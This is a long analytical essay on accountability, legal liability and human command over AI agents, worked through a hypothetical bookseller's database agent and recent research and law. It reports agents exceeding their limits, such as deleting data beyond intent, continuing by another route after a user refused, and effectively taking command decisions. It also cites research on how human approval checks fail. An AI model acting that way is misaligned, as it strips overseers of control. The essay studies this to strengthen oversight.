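Punishing an agent does little good, so people or organisations have to answer for what it does. On the night of the book launch, the bookseller's database agent rebuilt an index at 01:30 and slowed the shop badly. Suppose the shop also sells books for small publishers, who lost a night's sales. They would ask who was responsible, which can mean at least four things.

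### Four meanings of "responsible"

The agent *caused* the slowdown by sending the command. Whitcombe, who issued the warrant, had a *duty* to set sensible limits. Lindqvist, whom the warrant names as the accountable person, has to *explain* what happened to anyone entitled to ask. The bookseller may have to *pay* the publishers. With an agent, these four burdens fall on different parties, whereas all four could have fallen on William Boyce if his rigging had failed.

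An AI agent can cause harm, but that does not establish who should have prevented it. It can also follow rules, but it cannot hold a duty, because a duty requires that someone can demand performance and impose a consequence for failure. An agent has nothing to lose and no assets to pay with. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that American agency law reserves the roles of principal and agent for people, organisations and other bodies that can hold rights and obligations. A company could set money aside for claims against its agent, but the company would then bear the loss.

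That leaves explanation, and even there an agent can only help. Lindqvist could ask the agent why it chose that moment for the rebuild, and the answer might be useful. But Kolt and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) both warn that the reasoning a model writes down may not match the process that produced its action. Someone has to check the agent's account against other evidence and then defend the decision to use the agent.

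Some legal scholars are interested in holding AI agents directly accountable. This risks letting designers and operators excuse themselves by pointing to the agent's autonomy. Helen Nissenbaum described this kind of excuse in 1996 as using the "computer as scapegoat", and Kolt expects it to return with agents.

### Dividing the duties

Several parties shape what an agent does, and each can blame the others. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. The ability to prevent harm is also a good guide to assigning duties, since each party then answers for what it controls.

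| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (Whitcombe) | The warrant's terms | Limits that suit the job, and a holder that has passed its tests |
| Organisation running the agent (the bookseller) | The enforcement point, keys, records and staff | Checks that work, supervision, and compensation for outsiders |
| User (an engineer who gives the agent a task) | Instructions and approvals | Lawful instructions, and reading a request before approving it |
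| Developer (the model's supplier) | Training, testing and changes to the model | Disclosing known faults and giving notice of changes |
| Service acted upon (the cloud supplier) | Which requests it accepts | Checking tokens and reporting accurately what it did |

The bookseller should compensate outsiders even when another party was at fault. It chose to use an agent and profits from it, and a small publisher cannot find out whether the model, the token check or the warrant failed. The bookseller can try to recover the money from its suppliers, although a developer's standard terms may exclude most claims.

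A private person with a shopping assistant is issuer, user and principal at once, but controls little beyond the instructions and a few settings. Most of the duties an organisation would have should therefore fall on the company that provides the assistant.

Suppose Whitcombe gives the agent permission to delete rows but forgets to specify the table, and the agent deletes customers' addresses. The enforcement point applied the warrant correctly, so the fault is mainly Whitcombe's. The bookseller shares the fault if it let one person issue warrants for live databases without a second reader. The developer may also share it if a reasonably careful model would have asked before deleting addresses during a log clean-up.

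If the warrant does name the session log, but a bug in the enforcement point lets a cascading deletion through, Whitcombe has done nothing wrong. The bookseller answers to its customers because it ran the check, and may have a claim against whoever sold it the software. If the cloud supplier accepted a token after receiving notice of its withdrawal, the supplier is at fault. Proving this would take records from both companies.

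The index rebuild is a harder case because the limits were reasonable and the check worked. If duties covered only writing the warrant and enforcing it, nobody would have failed. But the novel's publisher had announced the release date, and Lindqvist could have suspended rebuilds for that night. Someone therefore needs a continuing duty to notice when the warrant no longer fits the circumstances. If the release had been a surprise, perhaps nobody would have been careless, and the only question would be who should bear the loss. Kolt quotes a principle from the agency literature under which a principal who chooses to act through an agent bears the foreseeable consequences.

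### Tracing an act to a person

To settle any of these cases, an investigator has to connect the act to a grant of authority and the grant to a person. A trail of signing keys helps with the first connection but does not complete the second. For the index rebuild, the bookseller's records should contain:

- the exact command, with all its arguments, the time and the result;
- the version and copy of the agent that sent it, and any agents that passed authority down to it;
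- the warrant's terms at that moment, including amendments;
- the enforcement point's decision, with the running totals and monitoring readings behind it;
- any human approval, tied to the exact command the person saw;
- the issuer's name, and the source of the issuer's own authority;
- the name of the accountable person on duty.

The readings matter because an entry of "allowed" alone would not show whether the rebuild was within its permitted hours or the enforcement point's clock was wrong. The last two items are easy to neglect, but Whitcombe may not have been entitled to authorise spending on storage, and Lindqvist may have been on holiday with no replacement assigned. The agent must not be able to edit any of these records, because an attacker who took control of it could then erase the evidence.

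### Three ways to prove authority

In *Position*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want outsiders to be able to verify whom an agent acts for. They would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that many websites use to let people sign in with an account from another company. One token identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs a third, the *delegation token*, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a longer account of the scheme, this token can also include an address for logging the agent's actions.

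A token that describes the agent can prevent some mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read only text and signs in to a patient portal with an ordinary login. The patient's file includes a video with a specialist's spoken comments. The portal treats the agent as a doctor, the agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor trusts the diagnosis. If the agent's token had listed this limitation, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

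The scheme establishes that an identified user gave an agent certain permissions, but not that the permissions were sensible. Users could describe limits in ordinary language, have a model turn them into rules, and then review the rules, but South and colleagues concede that the translation may be unreliable. They also acknowledge that the design concentrates private information in the companies that verify identities and sometimes relies on third parties to enforce the limits.

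*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) separates ownership from delegation. An ownership credential links the agent to the person responsible for it, and a delegation credential gives the agent a particular permission for a limited time. The agent may act only if it has both credentials, the current time is within the permitted period, and nobody has revoked the permission. The owner stays on record even after every permission has expired.

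Their system also compares the agent's behaviour with that of its registered model. In their example, Alice lets a trading agent make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Its response time has averaged 200 milliseconds. When it reaches 280, which differs from the average by more than the 45 milliseconds allowed, the system alerts Alice, and she revokes the permission. A $50,000 trade is already pending, but trades above $10,000 must wait about 13 minutes, so the revocation takes effect before the trade goes through. The system would not detect a substitute model if every measurement stayed within the tolerance.

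Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their system can prove who is liable but cannot make that person pay more than any money locked up in advance. Alice's key also does not give an injured trader the legal name and address needed to sue. If Alice claimed that a thief had used her key, the signature alone could not show whether that was true.

In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol from ChainIT, the company they help to run. It starts one step earlier than the other two, with a record of who in an organisation may authorise what. In their example, Jane, a finance director, may approve payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. A permanent record of the grant identifies her, the agent, the limits and the version of the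 company's rules that allowed her to make it. Because permissions change, the system checks before each payment that the grant is still in force.

Suppose the agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new supplier. Jane and a second approver must both approve the exact payment. The protocol calculates a digital fingerprint from details such as the amount and the destination account, so if a fraudster changes the account afterwards, the approvals no longer match the payment. The two approvals cover only that payment and don't change the agent's limits.

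Of the three, this comes closest to what an investigator at the bookseller would need, because it could show whether Whitcombe had the right to issue the warrant. But Blackburn and colleagues leave the rules to the customer. They also list problems the protocol cannot prevent, including approvers who collude and an honest approver who believes a false invoice. They do not guarantee that a court will admit the records as evidence or divide liability to match them. They are selling the system and illustrate it with an invented company, so how well it works in practice is an open question.

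### What agency law offers

Businesses have always had to act through people they cannot watch constantly, and agency law governs those relationships. Kolt asks which of its principles are useful for AI agents, without claiming that the law applies to them directly.

The principles on unclear instructions apply fairly well to AI agents. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, but doesn't specify what to sell, which customers to target or what marketing is acceptable. A human agent would have to interpret the instruction reasonably, in light of what the principal wanted, and sometimes ask for clarification. A human agent must also disclose important facts and put the principal's interests first. Kolt argues that AI agents do not show this loyalty to their users by default, and notes that profit-making companies build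 the most advanced ones. An AI travel agent might, for example, favour hotels that pay its developer.

The usual means of enforcing these principles work less well on AI agents. Incentives have little effect on software, and agents act too quickly and in too many places for ordinary monitoring. Agency law can even encourage carelessness. Kolt quotes another scholar's warning that a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal exercises. A company could therefore reduce its risk of liability by giving its agent more autonomy and supervising it less.

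By contrast, another agency rule makes principals liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. That rule would apply to a bookseller that deliberately left its agent unsupervised. But it would normally cover only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict.

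Kolt also sees a risk in holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care than general ones, as the law does with human specialists. Large developers might then avoid building agents for medicine or finance, leaving the work to smaller companies whose agents are less safe.

### Responsibility in long chains

Under agency law, an agent who appoints a subagent answers to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The bookseller's database agent cannot bear that responsibility for its log-cleaning helper, so the bookseller must. This is straightforward as long as every helper belongs to the same company.

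Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind are concerned with delegation chains that cross organisations, where responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody can tell who is to blame. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. For current AI systems, the zone covers almost any request that does not trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction. If agent A delegates to B, and B to C, a small misunderstanding can therefore pass down the chain unquestioned. For example, the bookseller might ask an outside firm's agent to "remove inactive customers", meaning from a mailing list, and a helper two steps away might delete their accounts.

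They want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous, or ask a person to check them. They would also let an agent delegate a task only if someone can verify the result. If nobody can, the agent would have to divide the task further. For example, an agent couldn't delegate "Remove inactive customers" until someone specified what the finished database should look like.

A may have no contract with C and no view of C's work, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report. A then has to judge only how well B monitors, perhaps using a certificate from an outside body. This keeps the checking manageable, but the signature proves only that B sent the report. If B and C use the same model, they may misunderstand an instruction in the same way, and B will then confidently report something false. B is also in an awkward position because, like NASA's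 trusted agents, it is reporting on a task it helped to arrange. It would be safer for each company in the chain to accept liability by contract to the one before it, whatever its agents report.

### The law in December 2026

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make them automatically liable, as they can still dispute the cause of the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable or show that someone else was partly at fault. A Californian bookseller could therefore not blame its agent for the index rebuild, but it could argue that such heavy traffic was unforeseeable, although the announced release date would weaken that argument.

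A tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result in 2024 without a special statute. As South and colleagues recount, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its website's chatbot had given a customer. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible.

South and colleagues also point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one fails to follow it, the other may be able to avoid the effects of an error that the procedure would have caught. A supplier that agreed to check an agent's spending limit but skipped the check might therefore be unable to hold the buyer to a mistaken order.

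The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took care. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if it doesn't. They must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions, which gives AI developers a reason to keep thorough records.

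Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, including injury, damage to property and the loss of data they do not use for work. A family could claim if a defective assistant destroyed its photographs. The small publishers could not claim for lost sales, and the bookseller could not claim for its business databases. Both would have to rely on contracts or other national law.

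The EU's AI Act imposes oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that maintains a bookshop's databases would probably not count as high-risk.

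A user's permission may not be enough for an agent to enter another company's website. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on Power, a service that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook's users had let Power into their accounts, but Facebook told Power in writing to stop and tried to block it. The court held that Power broke the federal law on computer fraud by carrying on, because the users' permission no longer sufficed once Facebook had refused. It compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but has been banned from the bank for bringing a shotgun.

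In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco took a similar view of an AI agent, Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop through a customer's Amazon account. The judge found that Comet probably entered these accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop while Amazon's lawsuit continued. Later that month the Ninth Circuit suspended the order while Perplexity appealed. The order concerned password-protected accounts. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit had doubted that the same federal law prohibits automated collection of pages open to everyone.

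Under these rulings, an agent needs permission from both the user and the website's owner to enter a private account, and a warrant from the user proves only the user's permission. South and colleagues hope that websites will admit agents that can show whom they represent, but an owner may be free to refuse even an agent with perfect credentials.

### A name without power

Naming an accountable person could make that person a scapegoat. Lindqvist's name is on the bookseller's warrant, but Whitcombe sets the limits, the supplier can change the model, and a finance director may have refused to pay for night staff. If something goes wrong, they can all blame Lindqvist. The bookseller could also satisfy an auditor by putting Lindqvist's name on every warrant without changing how it runs its agents.

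Removing the name would make this worse, because the publishers would have nobody to question. It would be better to match responsibility for the agent to the power to limit and stop it. Lindqvist should be able to reject a warrant before it takes effect, tighten its limits, and suspend the agent without asking anyone who would lose money from the delay. Lindqvist also needs timely information and enough hours to act on it. Whoever withholds any of these should answer for the consequences. If the finance director refused to pay for night staff, the director should explain why nobody was watching.

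The *Power Ventures* decision gives some support to this approach. The court held Power's chief executive personally liable along with the company because he had directed the company's actions. The AI Act's requirement that overseers have authority and support serves the same purpose for high-risk systems.

Even a person with full authority can oversee only a limited number of agents. Tomašev and colleagues call for organisations to establish how many one expert can handle without excessive fatigue or too many errors, and expect the number to depend on the task. If the bookseller made Lindqvist accountable for 200 agents, that accountability would exist mostly in name, and the managers who chose the number should share the blame for what Lindqvist missed.

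Some acts are also too fast for anyone to stop. The database agent can delete 50,000 rows in a single call, so it would be unfair to blame Lindqvist for not interrupting that call. But it is fair to ask Lindqvist why 50,000 was an acceptable limit, and why the agent was still deleting rows ten minutes after the first alarm.

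## Command: which decisions stay with people

The publishers can fairly question a limit of 50,000 rows because a person chose it. If the database agent had set the limit, it would have been deciding how much risk the bookseller should take, which is a command decision. Leaving command out of a warrant achieves little unless people keep certain decisions and have a real chance to make them.

### The reserved decisions

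*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates command from control, which armies usually speak of together. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control changes those conditions as events unfold. The paper describes both as functions, not ranks, so an observer can notice that software has taken over a function before anyone has decided whether it should.

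For the bookseller's agent to lack command, people have to keep five decisions.

| Decision | What the agent may do | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Report that searches are slow and suggest a remedy | Whether faster searches are worth the effort |
| Trading one aim against another | Estimate how much a rebuild would slow the shop | Whether faster searches tomorrow justify lost sales tonight |
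| Accepting risk for others | Estimate the chance that moving data will lose orders | Whether to expose customers to that chance |
| Directing people | Alert the on-call engineer | Which other work the engineer puts off |
| Issuing or widening warrants | Ask for more authority, or pass on part of its own | Whether to grant more |

People can't decide every trade-off themselves. Even choosing whether to delete 5,000 or 10,000 rows at a time involves a trade-off between speed and database load. The agent can make choices like that if a person has set the range and the consequences stay within the technical job.

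Risk to others is often the clearest reason to keep a decision with a person. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets an automated check approve all of an agent's actions in his own coding. When the agent reviews other teams' code for him, he goes back to approving each action himself.

A decision reserved for people has passed to an agent if the agent's choice settles the matter and nobody with authority has a realistic chance to choose differently. A person who clicks a button at the end may not have had that chance.

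### A veto that halts an operation

Suppose the bookseller plans to move its shop to new servers before Christmas, and an agent with a warrant over backups must first confirm that a complete copy of the database exists. It finds records missing from the copy and refuses to confirm it. The move stops, and the company pays for two sets of servers for another week.

The agent's veto is expensive, but it isn't command, because the agent has applied a requirement that people wrote, and a director can still waive that requirement and accept the risk. NASA's warrant holders could likewise block an unsafe design without running the programme. The veto would become command if nobody could waive the requirement in time, or if the agent could refuse because it thought the move was a poor use of money.

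Refusing to act can also be dangerous. An agent that won't switch a hospital to its backup generator because a test record is missing puts patients at risk. Where delay can do serious harm, the issuer has to decide beforehand whether it is worse for the agent to wrongly act or wrongly refuse, and who can overrule it in time.

### A route that cuts customers off

Suppose the bookseller also hosts online shops for forty small publishers. One of its two network connections fails, and the other can carry only half the traffic. An agent with a warrant to route traffic could keep the twenty busiest shops online, which would protect total sales, or keep all forty running slowly. Both options use ordinary routing commands, and the enforcement point would allow either.

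But choosing between them means weighing total sales against fair treatment of the smaller publishers, who would bear the loss. If nobody has told the agent which matters more, it exercises command for as long as the fault lasts.

Richard and colleagues describe the same shift in a hypothetical military system that reorders priorities between levels of command as a campaign develops. The right to decide passes to the system without anyone choosing to transfer it. The commander also can't tell from the new priorities whether the system has responded to fresh intelligence or misread the orders.

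The bookseller's directors could take the decision back by ranking the shops, or the principles for choosing between them, before any fault occurs. The agent would then apply their ranking and record which rule it used. If the ranking didn't cover a fault, the agent could keep every shop running slowly and call a manager.

### A hundred agents under one

An agent that divides a log clean-up among a hundred others is directing software, and each helper has only a share of its authority. A boatswain had similar authority over his mates. This becomes command when the agent changes the purpose of the work, however many helpers it has. It would do so if it took fifty helpers off the clean-up because it judged faster searches more important.

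AI agents could end up directing people without having any authority over them. If a hundred agents each send the staff questions and deadlines, the agents largely determine what the staff do that day. A manager should control how much work agents can create for people and the order in which people do it.

Delegation can also remove human checks. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence gathering. Each plan is sound on its own, but they are based on different positions and timetables for the same forces. Staff officers who used to settle such plans by talking to one another might have caught the conflict.

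### An agent that only selects options

An agent may need a warrant even if it never acts, because it can narrow the options people choose from. Suppose the bookseller's purchasing director asks an agent to find the three best cloud suppliers out of thirty, then picks one of the three. The agent has made part of the decision by ruling out the other twenty-seven.

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that early military systems for analysing surveillance have already narrowed the options people see before human review begins. A short briefing from the Royal Australian Air Force warns of the same effect, where leaders approve outcomes they never properly examined. The agent's choice of what to look up also matters, because its sources determine what the person knows.

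When an agent screens suppliers for a director, its work is clerical if the director set the criteria and can inspect the rejected suppliers. If the agent chose the criteria and nobody looks beyond its recommendation, it has decided how to weigh price against reliability, and the director's signature adds little. Richard and colleagues argue that a system whose recommendations people almost always approve has in effect taken over the decision, and they propose recording how often people reject a recommendation and why. A high approval rate is ambiguous, however, because it also rises when the recommendations improve.

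Warrants handle this case worst, because the agent never makes a request that an enforcement point could refuse. Protection has to come from how people use the advice. For example, the director could write down a preferred supplier before seeing the shortlist, or examine a few rejected suppliers each time.

### Mission command

Armies have long given capable subordinates more freedom than a warrant does. Under *mission command*, a commander tells a subordinate the aim and the reasons for it, then lets them choose the method. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* lists the principles behind this approach, including competence, trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. It is hard to practise even among people. In the same article, Townsend, the general in charge of training, said that many in the Army found the idea "confusing or insincere".

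Whitcombe might have ordered the database agent to "keep the shop fast during the book launch". A sensible deputy would have postponed the 01:30 index rebuild without a rule, and a capable agent might have done so too. Mission command is attractive because it copes with events the issuer didn't foresee. But an agent with only that order might also switch off the audit log to gain speed. A warrant would forbid this whatever the agent thought of it.

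In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, argues for treating AI agents as subordinates. At home, he runs dozens of agents that look for underpriced computer hardware. He says military units need agents that run on models the units control and can carry out a commander's intent when communications fail. He proposes a year-long trial in which about six officers would each lead ten people and many agents. The trial would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and exclude physical force.

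Nichols does not want agents to hold command. He writes that the commander who fielded them remains answerable for the whole risk, even when tasks pass down a chain of agents. He also points out that agents can fail together, because a flaw in one model, unlike one soldier's bad day, affects every agent that uses it.

Nichols's own evidence suggests that agents are hard to trust. One model succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, yet failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. We can reasonably expect a human subordinate who succeeds at hard work to succeed at easy work. Nichols proposes certifying agents for particular missions, setting the conditions for aborting in advance, and retesting a model after retraining. A warrant has much the same controls. His practical experience comes from a hobby in which he says he loses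 only his own money.

The two approaches can work together. Whitcombe could give the agent an aim and explain it, so the agent has some basis for judgement, and have the enforcement point apply fixed limits to whatever the agent decides.

### Other military proposals

Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, examines the gap between the authority a commander holds and what a system does before anyone can intervene. American policy requires that commanders be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, but it provides no mechanism for ensuring that they can. If a system acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can react, the commander is responsible for the result of a decision he or she never made.

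Oktenli's check would sit outside the model, as an enforcement point does. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a fixed time for authorisation and abort if none came. The stakes would determine who decides, so a system could gather more sensor data on its own but would need a person's approval for a strike near protected civilian buildings.

The argument for this is strong where stopping is safe. It is weaker against steps that are harmful in combination, a danger Oktenli himself raises, because each target can look unimportant on its own. To catch such combinations, the system would also need a record of earlier steps, like Muruaga's.

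In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025), of the National Defense University, put more weight on keeping people engaged. They reject the commercial idea of agents as "primary drivers" of decisions. They prefer *human-machine teaming*, in which software extends what people can perceive and work out, but people keep the judgement and responsibility. They call it "insubordination by algorithm" when a system does something unforeseen that exceeds its commander's intent. A record of the data behind a decision would not satisfy them, because it doesn't explain why the action was morally justified.

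*Losing the Loop* argues that the danger comes less from autonomy itself than from people who supervise passively. It calls for compulsory human checkpoints once a situation passes a set threshold. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), published a month later by the same authors, argues that a human veto over the final strike comes far too late, because software has by then positioned the forces and ranked the targets. It proposes building the commander's intent into the software as constraints and weights. Objectives, policy and other slow-changing matters would hold steady, while the system adjusted its faster reactions to local conditions.

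The article is right that approval at the end is a weak check, as the shortlist of suppliers shows. But weights determine how one aim is traded against another. A commander who fixes the weights keeps that decision, but if the system adjusts them as conditions change, which the design seems to allow, it may be making the trade itself. The article describes the idea mathematically but reports no test of it.

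### Does approving each action work?

Under *per-action approval*, an agent must ask a person before each action, so it formally has almost no authority of its own. But evidence from 2026 suggests that people approve nearly every request and miss most of the dangerous ones.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

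Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped only six that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer working on a live database. But greater care would have to make an enormous difference to close the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the bookseller's databases.

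Part of the problem is that people allow actions without seeing what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

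More time and a more realistic task help people catch an agent's errors, but they still miss many. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes made errors the standard checks didn't reveal. They fixed 28% of these errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they were confident that the program was right.

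Most participants checked the work, but often with the wrong test. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants' alertness also seemed to fade quickly. They fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is suggestive at best.

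People don't necessarily pay closer attention when they get fewer requests. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance saw about 11 requests instead of 18, yet they approved a larger share of the actions that went beyond the task. They felt no less in control than the other groups did.

### Escalation that a person can refuse

A company can still use human approval if it asks for approval less often and under better conditions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them.

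The reviewer needs enough time. If 100 agents each send two requests an hour and a proper review takes three minutes, each hour of requests needs 600 minutes of review, which would occupy ten people without a break. One person would have 18 seconds per request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and notes that it can begin well before any visible failure. The bookseller should therefore limit how many requests reach each reviewer and make the agents wait when the queue is full.

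A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Reviewers also need *information* about effects. A request to move the orders table should state which shops would slow down, for how long, whether the move is reversible and what will happen if they refuse. It often makes sense to show reviewers a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single requests. This may be because plans give people more to disagree with, but that is also a reason to ask people to review them. The enforcement point must then keep the agent within the approved plan.

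Finally, reviewers need the power to refuse. An engineer whose bonus depends on finishing the migration is a bad reviewer for it, and silence should normally count as a refusal. A refusal must also cover the effect of a command as well as the command itself. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one participant described refusing several requests and then seeing the agent continue by another approach. The participant could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the limit.

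*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long periods of supervision weaken the skill and attention that supervision requires. It recommends breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and planting known errors among the requests to see whether reviewers catch them. The bookseller could add one bad request a week, block it from being carried out, and give a reviewer who misses it a rest or more training. The paper warns that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance. If managers use the results to punish people, reviewers will probably learn to refuse anything unusual.

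### Speed and competition

A sceptic could accept all of this and still expect command to pass to agents, whatever limits a warrant contains. A company whose agents wait for approval will lose business to one whose agents don't, and an army that waits may lose a battle. Command can pass without anyone deciding to hand it over, as staff approve requests faster, then stop reading them, then switch them off. This is already happening where little is at stake. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks bypassed, and business customers who adopted its automated check complete about 25% more code changes.

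Oktenli replies that people can make their decisions before the action starts. Checking a fixed limit then barely slows the action. Many reserved decisions are not urgent anyway. For example, Whitcombe can take a week over a new warrant, and the directors can rank the forty shops when they have time.

He also argues that control makes fast systems usable, because commanders won't dare to rely on a system they can't limit. This is less convincing. The users who bypass permission checks are relying on agents they haven't limited, and managers under pressure may do the same. A company that wants to keep a limit should set it centrally, where neither the agent nor hurried staff can remove it.

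Annett and Giordano question whether faster is always better. They argue that commanders are valuable partly because they can slow events down, and that two opposing automated systems could escalate a conflict before anyone understood it. Speed may also move decisions up the chain of command instead of to machines. Air University's *Mission Command* describes a concern that senior commanders with instant access to information will bypass their subordinates and manage the details themselves.

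These replies don't cover a trade-off that nobody foresaw and that must be settled before a person can respond. If both of the bookseller's network connections start to fail in an unfamiliar way, the agent may have to choose within seconds whose shop stays online. The directors can either accept the losses and make it stop, or let it choose. If they let it choose, it has command for that moment, and they should admit this in writing. They could limit the grant to ten minutes, exclude irreversible actions, and require the agent to alert a manager as soon as the grant begins.
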